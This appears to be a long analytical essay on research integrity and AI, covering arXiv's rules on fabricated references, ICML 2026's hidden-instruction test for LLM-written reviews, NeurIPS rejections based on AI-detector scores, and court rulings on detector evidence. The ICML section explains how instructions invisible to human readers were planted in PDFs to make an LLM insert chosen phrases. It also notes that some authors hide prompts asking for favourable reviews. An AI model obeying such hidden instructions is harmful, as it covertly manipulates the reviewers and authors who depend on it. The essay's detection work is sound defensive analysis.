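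Selective enforcement may also work better than Richardson fears if most bad papers come from a few people. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he had informal evidence that they do. Natalie Khalil, founder of an AI peer-review company, objected that banned researchers will post elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this is no reason to let them post on arXiv, and that platforms need to work together.

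In October arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time (Gault, 2026). arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Unlike the ban, the cap requires no proof of wrongdoing, but it also holds back honest authors who have three papers ready. According to 澎湃新闻, one researcher pointed out that co-authors could get around it by taking turns to submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) found that arXiv received 42,000 new papers that month, more than in September.

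Those totals don't show whether the ban works, since its purpose is to make authors check what they submit. arXiv could find out by running one reference checker on submissions from before and after 14 May and having people check a sample of the references it flags.

### Making references harder to invent

The physicist who writes the 4gravitons blog wondered why arXiv's authors can invent references at all. In his old field, researchers copy ready-made citations from the INSPIRE database. arXiv could require nearly every citation to link to a real paper and show an error when one doesn't. Getting people to use such a system may be difficult. A reader replied that Wikipedia has a similar tool, but many editors find it easier to type references by hand.

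Diomidis Spinellis's *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (2026) describes how a journal could do this. Most articles published recently have a DOI, a permanent identifier that a registration agency stores with the title, authors and other details. Authors would embed the agency's record of each cited work in their PDF, and the journal's software would compare it with the agency's copy. A second check would compare the record with the printed reference, in case an LLM had retrieved the right record but written the wrong text. Embedding the records would also prevent many false flags, since the software would no longer have to read titles from badly laid-out pages. People would still have to check works without a DOI, including many older books.

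Spinellis is sceptical of such fixes because they can't show that a cited work supports the claim. He would rather stop requiring long reference lists. Such a list once showed that an author had studied the literature, but an LLM can now produce one in seconds. He points out that Einstein's paper on special relativity has no references. He would keep the references that support particular claims, and replace the customary survey of related work with a saved record of an AI-assisted literature search.

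Shorter reference lists would make checking fairer as well as quicker. If the false positive rate is 1% per reference and errors are independent, cutting the list from 50 references to ten would lower the chance that a paper with only real references is flagged from about 40% to about 10%. But shorter lists would harm researchers whose work goes uncited and readers who use the lists to find earlier studies.

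## ICML 2026: hidden instructions that expose AI-written reviews

For its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid an instruction in the papers it sent out for review, so that it could show a reviewer had used an LLM without judging the style of the review. The instruction usually made an LLM that read the file include two randomly chosen phrases in its answer. ICML rejected 497 papers because one author of each had used an LLM to review other people's work after agreeing not to.

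### Two policies for reviewers

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Before setting the 2026 rule, the program chairs surveyed past reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a divided community. In the survey that asked about a complete ban, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred it as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some use. Only 74 people replied, so these figures are rough. The chairs decided to run two policies side by side.

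Policy A banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, look for related work and polish a finished review, provided the service did not train on the text. They still had to judge the paper themselves, and could not ask an LLM to list strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors.

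Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper only if they were willing to review under it themselves. Each reviewer stated a preference and received one policy for all their assigned papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that no reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

Most reviewers under the ban (Policy A) had not asked for it, though. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,726 reviewers preferred Policy A and 8,387 would accept either policy. Its counts imply that ICML assigned about 7,500 of those 8,387 to the ban.

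### How the test worked

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of its inventors, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. ICML's version had four steps:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling an LLM to use both in its review.
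3. Software searched each review for the two phrases assigned to that paper.
4. A person read every flagged review to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer who had noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most LLMs followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

There are 170,000 ways to choose the first phrase and 169,999 ways to choose the second. Since the order doesn't matter, there are about 14.4 billion pairs, so the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion.

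The chance of a false accusation is higher than that, because a long review may contain several dictionary phrases and ICML had about 53,000 reviews to test under Policy A. Rao and colleagues deal with both problems by imagining that people have already written all the reviews, and that the organisers draw the phrases only afterwards. The real order makes no difference, since an instruction that reviewers can't see can't affect what they write. If a review happens to contain three of 1,000 possible phrases, a random draw will pick one of those three with a probability of 3 in 1,000. The chance of at least one false flag anywhere can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual reviews. Therefore

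chance of any false flag ≤ matches in all reviews / number of possible choices

At ICML, each choice was a pair of phrases. Suppose every review contained eight phrases from the dictionary, which make 28 pairs. The 53,000 reviews would then contain about 1.5 million pairs, and dividing by 14.4 billion gives about 0.0001. The number eight is made up, but the result equals the probability that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for the real reviews, a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one.

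The calculation works only if the number of possible choices is large compared with the number of matches. Rao and colleagues searched 10,022 ICLR reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, for three kinds of phrase. The last column applies their formula to those reviews.

| Kind of phrase | Possible choices | Matches per review | False flags to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation, such as "Smith et al. (2019)" | 109,989 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
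| Stock opening, such as "This paper explores the key aspect" | 1,200 | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| Uncommon technical term | 1,000 | 4.6 | 46 |

Technical terms are a poor choice because reviewers use them anyway. Rao and colleagues could prevent the false flags by excluding the reviews and terms with the most matches before checking which terms had been drawn, but the test then caught at most 4% of the LLM-written reviews they had added to the collection. With invented citations, the test caught all of the added reviews while keeping the chance of any false flag below 1%.

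### What ICML found

On 18 March 2026 the chairs announced that the test had flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all under Policy A. They deleted the flagged reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, so the chairs also deleted their other reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

Nearly every paper submitted to ICML has to name one of its authors as its reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other papers in return. Of the 506 flagged reviewers, 398 held this role for 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, and the chairs rejected those papers. The other 108 were not the designated reviewers of any active submission. (The chairs' first announcement wrongly linked all 506 to the rejected papers, and they corrected it eight days later.)

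Some of the people caught wrote to the chairs to accept responsibility. The announcement describes a human check of every flag, but no chance for reviewers to reply before ICML rejected their papers. Asking them first would have been fairer, even with evidence this strong, because the bound covers only coincidental matches, not administrative mistakes such as comparing a review with the wrong paper's phrases.

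### Stronger evidence, but only of careless use

ICML's error bound comes from its random choice of phrases, so unlike an AI-text detector's false positive rate, it doesn't depend on how anyone writes. A reviewer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may repeatedly trigger a detector, but is no more likely than anyone else to write two phrases drawn at random from a dictionary. The flags also remain reliable if violations are rare, because chance matches are so unlikely.

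An accused reviewer can also examine the evidence by comparing the instruction in the PDF with the phrases in the review, and can't dismiss the match as a matter of style.

But the test misses most LLM use. The chairs say it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the PDF to an LLM and paste in the answer, and people who know about the test can get around it. Kim and colleagues report that in an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents who had worked under Policy A admitted using an LLM. The survey excluded the people ICML had caught. If the same share of all the uncaught reviewers under the ban used one, about 2,300 went undetected, more than four for each one caught. The true number could be higher, since the respondents were unusually conscientious and Pangram's detector found signs of AI in about half of a sample of reviews from papers under the ban.

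The ban still had some effect. ICML randomly assigned some of the flexible reviewers to a policy, and Pangram classified 48% of the sampled reviews under Policy A as human-written, compared with 35% under Policy B. Because the assignment was random, reviewers' own preferences can't explain the difference.

### Whether a hidden test is a trap

NeurIPS used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some of its reviewers objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) quotes both.

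ICML's chairs say they acted because the reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, and peer review depends on people keeping such agreements. "The thing we must protect most actively is our trust in each other," they wrote. ICML had also announced in December 2025 that it planned to use automated tools to detect LLM use, though it had not said which ones. Its policy warned reviewers that a breach could get their own papers rejected.

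Given that notice, the word "trap" seems too strong. A trap usually tempts people to do something they might not otherwise have done, whereas ICML's instruction had no effect until a reviewer had already broken the rule, so it was closer to an unannounced inspection. Auer is right that such tests treat everyone as a possible suspect, but so do the checks that journals and conferences run on authors.

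However, hidden instructions can harm authors. Auer told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors do hide instructions asking an LLM for a favourable review. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids this, and if a paper breaks the rule, ICML may reject all papers by each of its authors, even those who didn't know about the instruction.

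ICML can consistently ban authors' hidden instructions while using its own, because authors use them to try to change the verdict, whereas ICML used them only to get two phrases into the review. But a reviewer who finds hidden text can't always tell who put it there. NeurIPS replied individually to reviewers who noticed its prompts and told them not to penalise the papers. It would be safer to tell all reviewers beforehand that the conference adds hidden text, and to check the authors' original file before accusing anyone. Some careless reviewers might then escape detection, but that is better than rejecting an innocent author's paper.

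### Co-authors who could not have known

Before the review period, the chairs warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) that ICML might reject all the papers of any reviewer who neglected their duties. In practice, they rejected only the papers for which the offender was the designated reviewer.

A penalty of this kind is probably needed, because many people review for ICML only so they can submit a paper. ICML aimed to assign each of them five or six papers to review and allowed no reduced loads. These reviewers might be relieved to be removed from the pool, but they would not want to lose a paper.

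But a rejection also punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong. Holding a whole team responsible for a false reference is easier to defend, since every author can read the reference list. Reviews are confidential, so a doctoral student can't check what her supervisor submitted about another paper. She could only have protected herself by choosing a different reviewer at the start. ICML could instead have barred the offender from submitting the following year, or let the co-authors supply a replacement reviewer. Some survey respondents proposed bans of several years for poor or clearly LLM-generated reviews.

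The rejections also had a downside for readers. ICML accepted about 27% of submissions, so if the 497 papers were typical, it would otherwise have accepted about 130 of them. The test had found nothing wrong with any of these papers, but like the papers ACL rejected, they would need a second round of review elsewhere.

### Reviews lost halfway through

The deletions left some papers short of reviews, and area chairs had to look for replacements. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. Papers at ICML received almost four reviews on average, so the rejections may have wasted up to about 1,900 reviews. The chairs also expected some reviewers to stop responding once ICML had rejected their papers.

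Deleting a flagged review was clearly right when the authors had insisted on Policy A, since ICML had promised them a review without LLMs. It was less clearly right when they had allowed Policy B, because they had accepted that a reviewer might give their paper to an LLM, and a hurried replacement could be worse than the flagged review. An area chair could have judged the flagged review on its merits, as at ICLR.

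### A broken promise or a bad review

The chairs said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who studied a paper for a day and then gave an LLM the PDF and a draft review to polish could fail the test, as could one who never opened the paper. Policy B would have allowed what the first reviewer did. The test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under that policy, and ICML took no action on the flagged reviews.

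*AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 51 reviewers flagged in more than half of their reviews had probably let a chatbot do their thinking. This suspicion is reasonable because repeated flags suggest a habit of pasting in an LLM's text, but the phrases can't show whether those reviewers had read the papers.

ICML's randomised experiment gives some indirect evidence about quality. Among the papers whose authors allowed Policy B, the organisers randomly switched 10% to Policy A. Kim and colleagues found that ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others, and that average scores were almost identical. Reviews of the papers that stayed under Policy B were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length.

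Limited help from an LLM therefore seems to have made little difference to which papers ICML published. This weakens the case that a total ban protects the research record. The experiment doesn't show that pasted reviews are harmless, since Policy B also prohibited them and many reviewers ignored their policy. The better argument for enforcing Policy A is that ICML had promised it to authors.

### Reactions and later use

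Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" and were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews. He helped invent the test and ran it, so he is not a neutral judge of its reception. Marie Soulière, head of editorial ethics at Frontiers, told Nature that the case showed a community "in need of clear guidance on responsible AI use" (reprinted in Library Learning Space, 2026). Her point fits Policy B better than Policy A, which was hard to misunderstand. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under Policy B reported at least one forbidden use, and reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or uncertainty about the limits.

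Shah shared the method with NeurIPS, but the conference's version may provide weaker evidence. The Transmitter gives "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper" as examples of its telltale phrases. People also write such phrases without AI. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, it did not choose them at random for each one, and ICML's error bound would not apply. A reviewer who habitually writes "the claims of the paper" could then match part of the test repeatedly.

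Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announce in *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* that ICML will use Policy B for all papers in 2027. They now think that conferences may do better with clear examples and incentives for good reviewing than with restrictions they can't enforce. The change removes most of the hidden test's value as proof of a violation. Reviewers will be allowed to give a paper to an LLM and have it polish their text, so both phrases could appear in a review that follows the rules.

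## NeurIPS 2026: papers rejected on a detector's score

ICML could support each accusation by pointing to two phrases in a review. The NeurIPS Position Paper Track had much less evidence in 2026 when it rejected 178 of 969 submissions for breaking its rule on AI-written text. For 77 of them, the only ground it gave was an AI-text detector's score.

Position papers argue for a view about the field instead of reporting new results. The track began in 2025 with nearly 700 submissions, according to NeurIPS, so submissions grew by about 40% in a year. Even in that first year, around 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, NeurIPS (2026) reported. The chairs had to find emergency reviewers, and decisions came so late that some authors missed deadlines elsewhere.

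### A rule about who writes the words

The chairs explained the rule and the rejections in a second post (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors could use AI in the research behind a paper, but people had to write most of the paper itself. In the main text, they could use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Under the policy, a breach could lead to desk rejection.

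The chairs' main reason was that AI-generated text saves authors time but makes more work for reviewers. Such text is often slick, they wrote, but it can drift away from what the authors meant, and a reviewer then has to work out whether the argument holds together. The chairs accept that a careful author could check every line and use an LLM only to rephrase their own ideas. But a reader can't tell from the finished paper whether the author did this.

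This reasoning is stronger for position papers than for most others, because a reviewer has no data or code to examine apart from the argument. But it doesn't quite justify the rule, since reviewers lose time to arguments that nobody has checked, and people can write those without AI.

A detector measures something close to what the rule forbids, which is a practical advantage. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe ordinary AI-text detection as the special case in which the policy is "no AI-generated content". In the Position Paper Track, unlike at most conferences, correctly flagging most of a paper as AI-generated is good evidence of a violation, provided the detector can distinguish copy-editing from rewriting.

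### From windows to a score

The chairs used Pangram 3.3.2, which splits a paper into windows, normally 250 to 350 words long, and gives each one a probability of containing AI-generated text. A window above 0.75 counts as AI, and the paper's score is the percentage of its windows that do. For example, a 6,000-word paper with 20 windows, 18 of them above 0.75, scores 90%.

A window counts in full even if a person wrote some of its sentences. The chairs point out that a score of 100% therefore doesn't mean an LLM wrote the whole paper.

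On the first run, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and compared the submissions with other sets of papers, including those accepted by FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers often resemble position papers.

| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position Paper Track 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
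| Position Paper Track 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Scores rose sharply in both NeurIPS tracks, but position papers had by far the most text that the detector attributed to AI. This may be partly because an essay is easier to generate than a dataset.

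The chairs then worried that large windows exaggerated the problem. Suppose an LLM wrote 200 of every 300 words in a paper and a person wrote the other 100. If the detector uses 300-word windows and flags any that are mostly AI-written, the paper scores 100%. If it uses 100-word windows that happen to line up with the switches between AI and human text, the same paper scores 67%.

But a short window gives the detector less text to analyze, so it misses more AI-generated text. The chairs measured this effect on ten "position papers" that ChatGPT had written in full.

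| Window size | Average score of the ten ChatGPT papers | ChatGPT papers scoring 90% or more | 2026 submissions scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 | 42.7% |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 | 12.7% |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 0 | not reported |

The chairs chose windows of about 100 words. This setting alone cut the number of submissions scoring at least 90% from about 415 to 123.

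Lower sensitivity probably accounts for only part of the drop. Three of the ten ChatGPT papers fell below 90% with the smaller windows. If 30% of the high-scoring real submissions had also fallen below 90%, the share scoring at least 90% would have dropped from 42.7% to about 30%. It dropped to 12.7%, which suggests that many of the papers mixed human and AI writing. Ten papers are too few to be sure, and authors may have used LLMs whose text is harder to recognise in short stretches.

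### Who lost a paper

The chairs did not apply a single cut-off. They combined the score with what authors had declared and what else they had submitted.

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them above this score, or an author had another desk-rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
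| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Authors asked for evidence |

The 178 rejections are "not subject to appeal under standard circumstances". The other 123 groups of authors could keep their papers in review by showing that they had followed the rule.

The post doesn't give the window size behind these scores. It can't be the default size, because about 415 papers scored at least 90% with default windows and the chairs acted against only 301 in total. With windows of about 100 words, 123 papers scored at least 90%, yet the first row contains 77. The post does not explain the difference of 46. The likeliest explanation is that the chairs counted each paper once, and put 46 of the highest-scoring papers in other rows because they also met one of the further conditions. In that case, the score alone would have been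 enough to reject 123 papers. (The group asked for evidence also numbers 123, which may be a coincidence or a slip.)

If the chairs did use the smaller windows, they were lenient overall. About 600 submissions scored at least 50%, so the chairs must have taken no action on roughly 300 of them.

The further conditions are harder to defend than the scores. If a doctoral student's paper scores 82%, the chairs would normally ask her for evidence. But if her supervisor is also an author of another desk-rejected paper, they reject hers without an appeal. The other paper is some evidence of a habit on the supervisor's part, but little evidence of who wrote this one. It is even weaker evidence if the detector was wrong about the other paper. A detector that misclassifies one person's writing will probably do so in every paper that person writes, so a second false positive can seem to confirm the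 first.

The condition about declarations makes some sense for authors who denied using AI, even though it means rejecting their paper at 55% while asking other authors at 85% for an explanation. Authors who say they used no AI can't explain the score by permitted copy-editing, and detectors make very few mistakes on unaided writing. A high score is therefore better evidence against a flat denial than against a declaration of light editing. This doesn't apply to authors who merely left the declaration out, since they may have used an LLM to correct spelling and thought it too trivial to mention.

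### What the chairs tested

None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022, all published before ChatGPT, scored even 50%. If the detector's real false positive rate is *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 159 papers is

(1 − *f*)<sup>159</sup>

This falls to 5% when *f* is about 1.9%, so the test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence but can't rule out a rate of 1%. At 1.9%, the detector would wrongly flag about 18 papers if people had written all 969 submissions without AI, so such errors can't explain most of the 178 rejections. The true rate is probably much lower, since the same version of Pangram made one mistake on 5,000 older abstracts in an independent test.

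However, the 1.9% limit applies to papers scored with default windows and a threshold of 50%. To reject papers, the chairs mostly used final thresholds of 80% or 90%, apparently with smaller windows, and they published no results for the 2022 papers under those conditions. A higher threshold can only reduce false flags, and smaller windows probably reduce them too, so the limit may well be too high for the chairs' procedure.

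The 2022 papers also can't show what happens when authors use AI as the rule allows. To test this, the chairs took one passage of about 100 words from each of ten FAccT papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 change it in different ways. They classed proofreading and light copy-editing as clearly permissible, and heavy line editing, reorganising an argument, translation and several rounds of joint revision as borderline. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as generating a passage from a one-sentence plan, but none of the "permissible uses". It is unclear whether that phrase includes the borderline ones. Pangram also flagged no passage in which the LLM had written only the last 20% or less.

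These results are reassuring about proofreading, but they rest on ten texts. If the detector flagged a quarter of all proofread passages, a sample of ten would contain no flags about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, the error rate could be as high as 26%.

That doesn't mean the chairs might have wrongly rejected a quarter of honest authors. If one window in four were wrongly flagged in every proofread paper, a typical paper would score about 25% and pass easily. Honest authors would be at risk of rejection only if the errors were concentrated in certain papers, for instance because some people's prose looks machine-written throughout once an LLM has corrected it. The chairs tested only one passage from each paper, so we can't tell from their trial how the errors are distributed. To find out, they could have had an LLM proofread the ten papers in full and then scored each as a whole.

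An anonymous law professor, arguing in the legal publication Above the Law against law reviews' use of Pangram, cites a very different finding, that it flags 64–80% of "light edits". These edits were Gemini's rewrites in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, and they went well beyond correcting grammar. The NeurIPS chairs would probably have called them borderline at best. Both results can be true if Pangram ignores corrected commas and flags reworded paragraphs. In that case, the authors most at risk of an unfair rejection are those who wrote a complete draft and had an LLM rework or translate it. The chairs' own classification leaves these authors' status unclear.

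### A validation that expires

The chairs used only one LLM in their trials of editing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, the same version of Pangram missed 6.5% of abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those rewritten by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Muse-Glimmer appeared after the NeurIPS rejections, so it did not affect them. But if detection rates differ similarly between other LLMs, two authors who broke the rule in the same way could face different outcomes because they used different chatbots.

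It also means that the track can't rely on its 2026 validation in 2027. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September, and a detector can suddenly fail on text from a new LLM. The researchers trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. One trained on the output of Meta's earlier LLMs caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although detectors trained this way had caught nearly all the rewrites by the LLM just before it.

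Adding a detector for each new LLM increases false positives. The researchers ran 23 detectors together and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. The combination caught at least 98.6% of each LLM's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts because each detector added its own mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 LLMs flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A conference that tests its detector only for false positives would not notice the missed rewrites.

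### When a correct flag is enough

Rejecting every flagged paper could be a bad policy even if the detector made no mistakes, as Jessica (2026) argued in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* soon after the announcement. She divides authors into three types. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing themselves. Type B authors leave most of the thinking and writing to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas and prompt an LLM until it has written them up.

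A good detector flags types B and C and almost never flags type A. The probability that a flagged paper comes from type B is then roughly

*B* / (*B* + *C*)

where *B* and *C* are the shares of the two types among all authors. The detector's error rates have dropped out of the formula because they are so small. If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, two-thirds of flagged papers come from type B.

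Whether that justifies rejection depends on how bad each mistake is. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, the chairs should reject only when the probability that the paper is unacceptable is above 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds, which is exactly the probability in Jessica's example. With 25% of authors in type C, the probability drops to 62%, and a flag alone is no longer enough. If wrongly rejecting a paper is three times as bad, the required probability rises to 75%.

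Jessica stresses that her numbers are guesses. The chairs could have estimated the real figures by having people read a random sample of the flagged papers and judge the arguments, but their post doesn't mention anyone doing this.

Her model treats a type C paper as acceptable, but the track's rule forbids it. The model therefore tests whether the rule is a good one, not whether the chairs enforced it badly. The answer depends on how many researchers with something to say now have an LLM write it up. One reader of her post would reject both types unless the authors explained at the start what the AI had done.

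Jessica doubts that discouraging AI writing currently harms science as much as reviewing many more questionable papers would. She also expects authors to avoid phrasing that raises the detector's score, which takes effort away from the research. Another reader complained that honest authors now have a reason to pay detector companies to check their drafts before someone else does.

### Proving that you wrote it

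The call for papers gave authors fair notice of the rule, but less notice of how the chairs would enforce it. The policy reproduced in the post doesn't mention a detector or a threshold, or tell authors to save their drafts. The chairs also concede that terms such as "copy-editing" are "inherently ambiguous". A researcher who drafted in Korean and had an LLM translate the paper could not have known from the rule whether this was allowed.

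The chairs were unusually open about their evidence. They published the thresholds, the tests and the number of papers in each group, so rejected authors at least know the basis for the decision. The law professor in Above the Law objects that a quick rejection from a law review "conveys no information", because the author can't tell whether the software or the quality of the article was responsible. NeurIPS avoided that problem, but its post doesn't say whether authors received their own scores or the list of flagged windows. They would need these to point out, for example, that the flagged pages were the ones an LLM had translated.

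On the burden of proof, the chairs were explicit. They wrote that it would be "inappropriate for the research community as a whole to bear the cost" of finer distinctions between responsible and irresponsible users of AI. The 123 groups of authors who could reply had until 15 June to supply three things:

1. A link to an online copy of the paper with its version history.
2. Three marked versions: one from before the AI edits, one from just after the largest AI edits, and the paper as submitted.
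3. An analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance, and that people had checked its work afterwards.

Authors who wrote in an online editor may have had all of this already, but those who worked in a single file on a laptop probably did not. The chairs expect such records to become normal only "in future years". Asking for drafts is reasonable when authors happen to have them, but rejecting a paper because its authors did not keep records that nobody had told them to keep is much harsher.

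The procedure also works better for authors who used an LLM than for those who didn't. Someone who wrote every word has no version from "after the AI edits" to mark. The chairs say they may consider "well-motivated equivalents", so such an author could presumably send ordinary drafts, but they have to ask for an exception.

The rule limits how much of the wording may come from AI, but the dossier the chairs requested is supposed to show that the ideas came from people and that people checked the result. An author whose LLM had rephrased every paragraph without adding anything could break the rule and still produce a satisfactory dossier. The dossier is the better test because it addresses the chairs' own worry about unchecked arguments. But the 178 groups of authors with no appeal never had the chance to submit one, and some of them might have passed.

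The track had been more careful the year before. In an update on the 2025 round, NeurIPS said it had considered each desk-rejected paper in two independent passes and was thinking about a public appeals process. The 2026 post does not describe anyone reading individual papers before rejection, whereas at ICLR at least three people examined every paper flagged for a false reference. Under the NeurIPS handbook, authors accused of plagiarism get a chance to respond before the chairs decide.

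Workload is the obvious defence. If each paper would have had three reviews, rejecting 178 papers avoided more than 500 reviews in a track that had recently lost a third of its reviewers. Hearing every author would have taken only a small part of the time saved. If a dossier takes half an hour to read, the 123 that the chairs requested would take about 60 hours, and another 178 would add about 90, or 18 hours for each of the five chairs and assistant chairs. They could have reduced this by inviting short replies and asking for full dossiers only where a reply raised a real doubt.

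NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many of the 123 groups replied or how many kept their papers in review. Those numbers would be the first direct evidence of how often the procedure was wrong, but they would cover only papers with scores from 80% to 90%, and some authors would have lost their place in review because they had no drafts.

### Detector scores in court

Students accused of using AI have challenged universities in court over similar evidence, and judges have had to decide what an accused person is entitled to when a case starts with suspicious text. These rulings don't govern conferences, and having a paper rejected is less serious than being expelled.

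In January 2026, a New York trial court annulled a private university's finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ.*). Turnitin's detector had given his history essay an AI score of 100%. He denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which indicated that a person had written it. The university had recorded a violation and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

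Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, found that the university had no valid basis for its decision. After reporting Newby, his professor emailed him to say he thought the integrity office would reach its own view, and encouraged him to contest the finding. The judge held that this email undermined the accusation. She also criticised the university for ignoring the other detectors' results and not letting Newby consult an adviser of his choice. The official who had issued the finding was also in charge of the appeal, which in her view left the appeal with little meaning.

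New York courts give private universities wide discretion and mainly ask whether they acted rationally and followed their own rules. Marber's point was that the university had to consider the two favourable scores. She did not rule that detector scores are unreliable, and the favourable ones were poor evidence because free detectors often miss AI text. The Position Paper Track gave 178 groups of authors no ordinary way to submit anything for it to consider.

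A decision reached through a fuller procedure can survive an appeal even when the evidence is open to question. The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, over his alleged use of AI on an exam where it was banned. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the decision in February 2026. Yang had months of notice, and at a formal hearing he could question witnesses with an advocate's help. The hearing panel relied on irrelevant sources, missing citations, inconsistent testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, not on AI-detection evidence.

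That last ground is weak, because experts have done badly when researchers tested them on this. A fair hearing doesn't make an unreliable kind of evidence accurate, but it lets the accused challenge it. A federal court had already dismissed one of Yang's other lawsuits in October 2025. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, the court found that detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal satisfied due process.

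Dutch law puts the burden of proof on the institution. In a 2026 decision, an appeals board at the University of Groningen wrote that examiners must prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, because a finding of fraud harms the student. The standard comes from the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, which applied it to three AI cases in the summer of 2026.

Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* describes two cases in which students submitted earlier drafts or notes to explain errors in their work. A marketing student had false references in his thesis. He said ChatGPT had garbled them when he asked it to reorganise the list, and he produced an earlier version without the errors. The university thought three more citations were invented, but the judge searched for them himself, found all three works and cleared the student. A law student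 blamed her errors on hurried notes and submitted the notes, but the errors weren't in them. She lost, although there was no conclusive proof that she had used AI.

In both cases the drafts were useful because someone compared them with the disputed text. The British student ombudsman, the OIA, took a similar view in a complaint reported in Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. The OIA found that a university had not properly considered a student's essay planning. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

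Most of what mattered in these cases takes little effort. The accused could see the evidence and reply to it, and someone read the reply. A conference can't hold a trial for every paper, and it would be unreasonable to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt before a desk rejection, which editors also use for papers that are merely out of scope.

### Asking authors about their papers

Besides checking version histories, editors can also interview authors to find out whether they stand behind a text. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, who had helped run ICML's hidden test, tried this at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal he co-edits. He chose ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk about them before review (机器之心, 2026, *AI代写论文露馅？*).

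One author withdrew their paper, another was too busy to meet and a third missed the appointment. Shah met the other seven papers' authors, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. He asked basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant, and then more detailed questions about the theory and experiments. For three papers, the authors could not answer even the basic questions. The journal rejected all ten.

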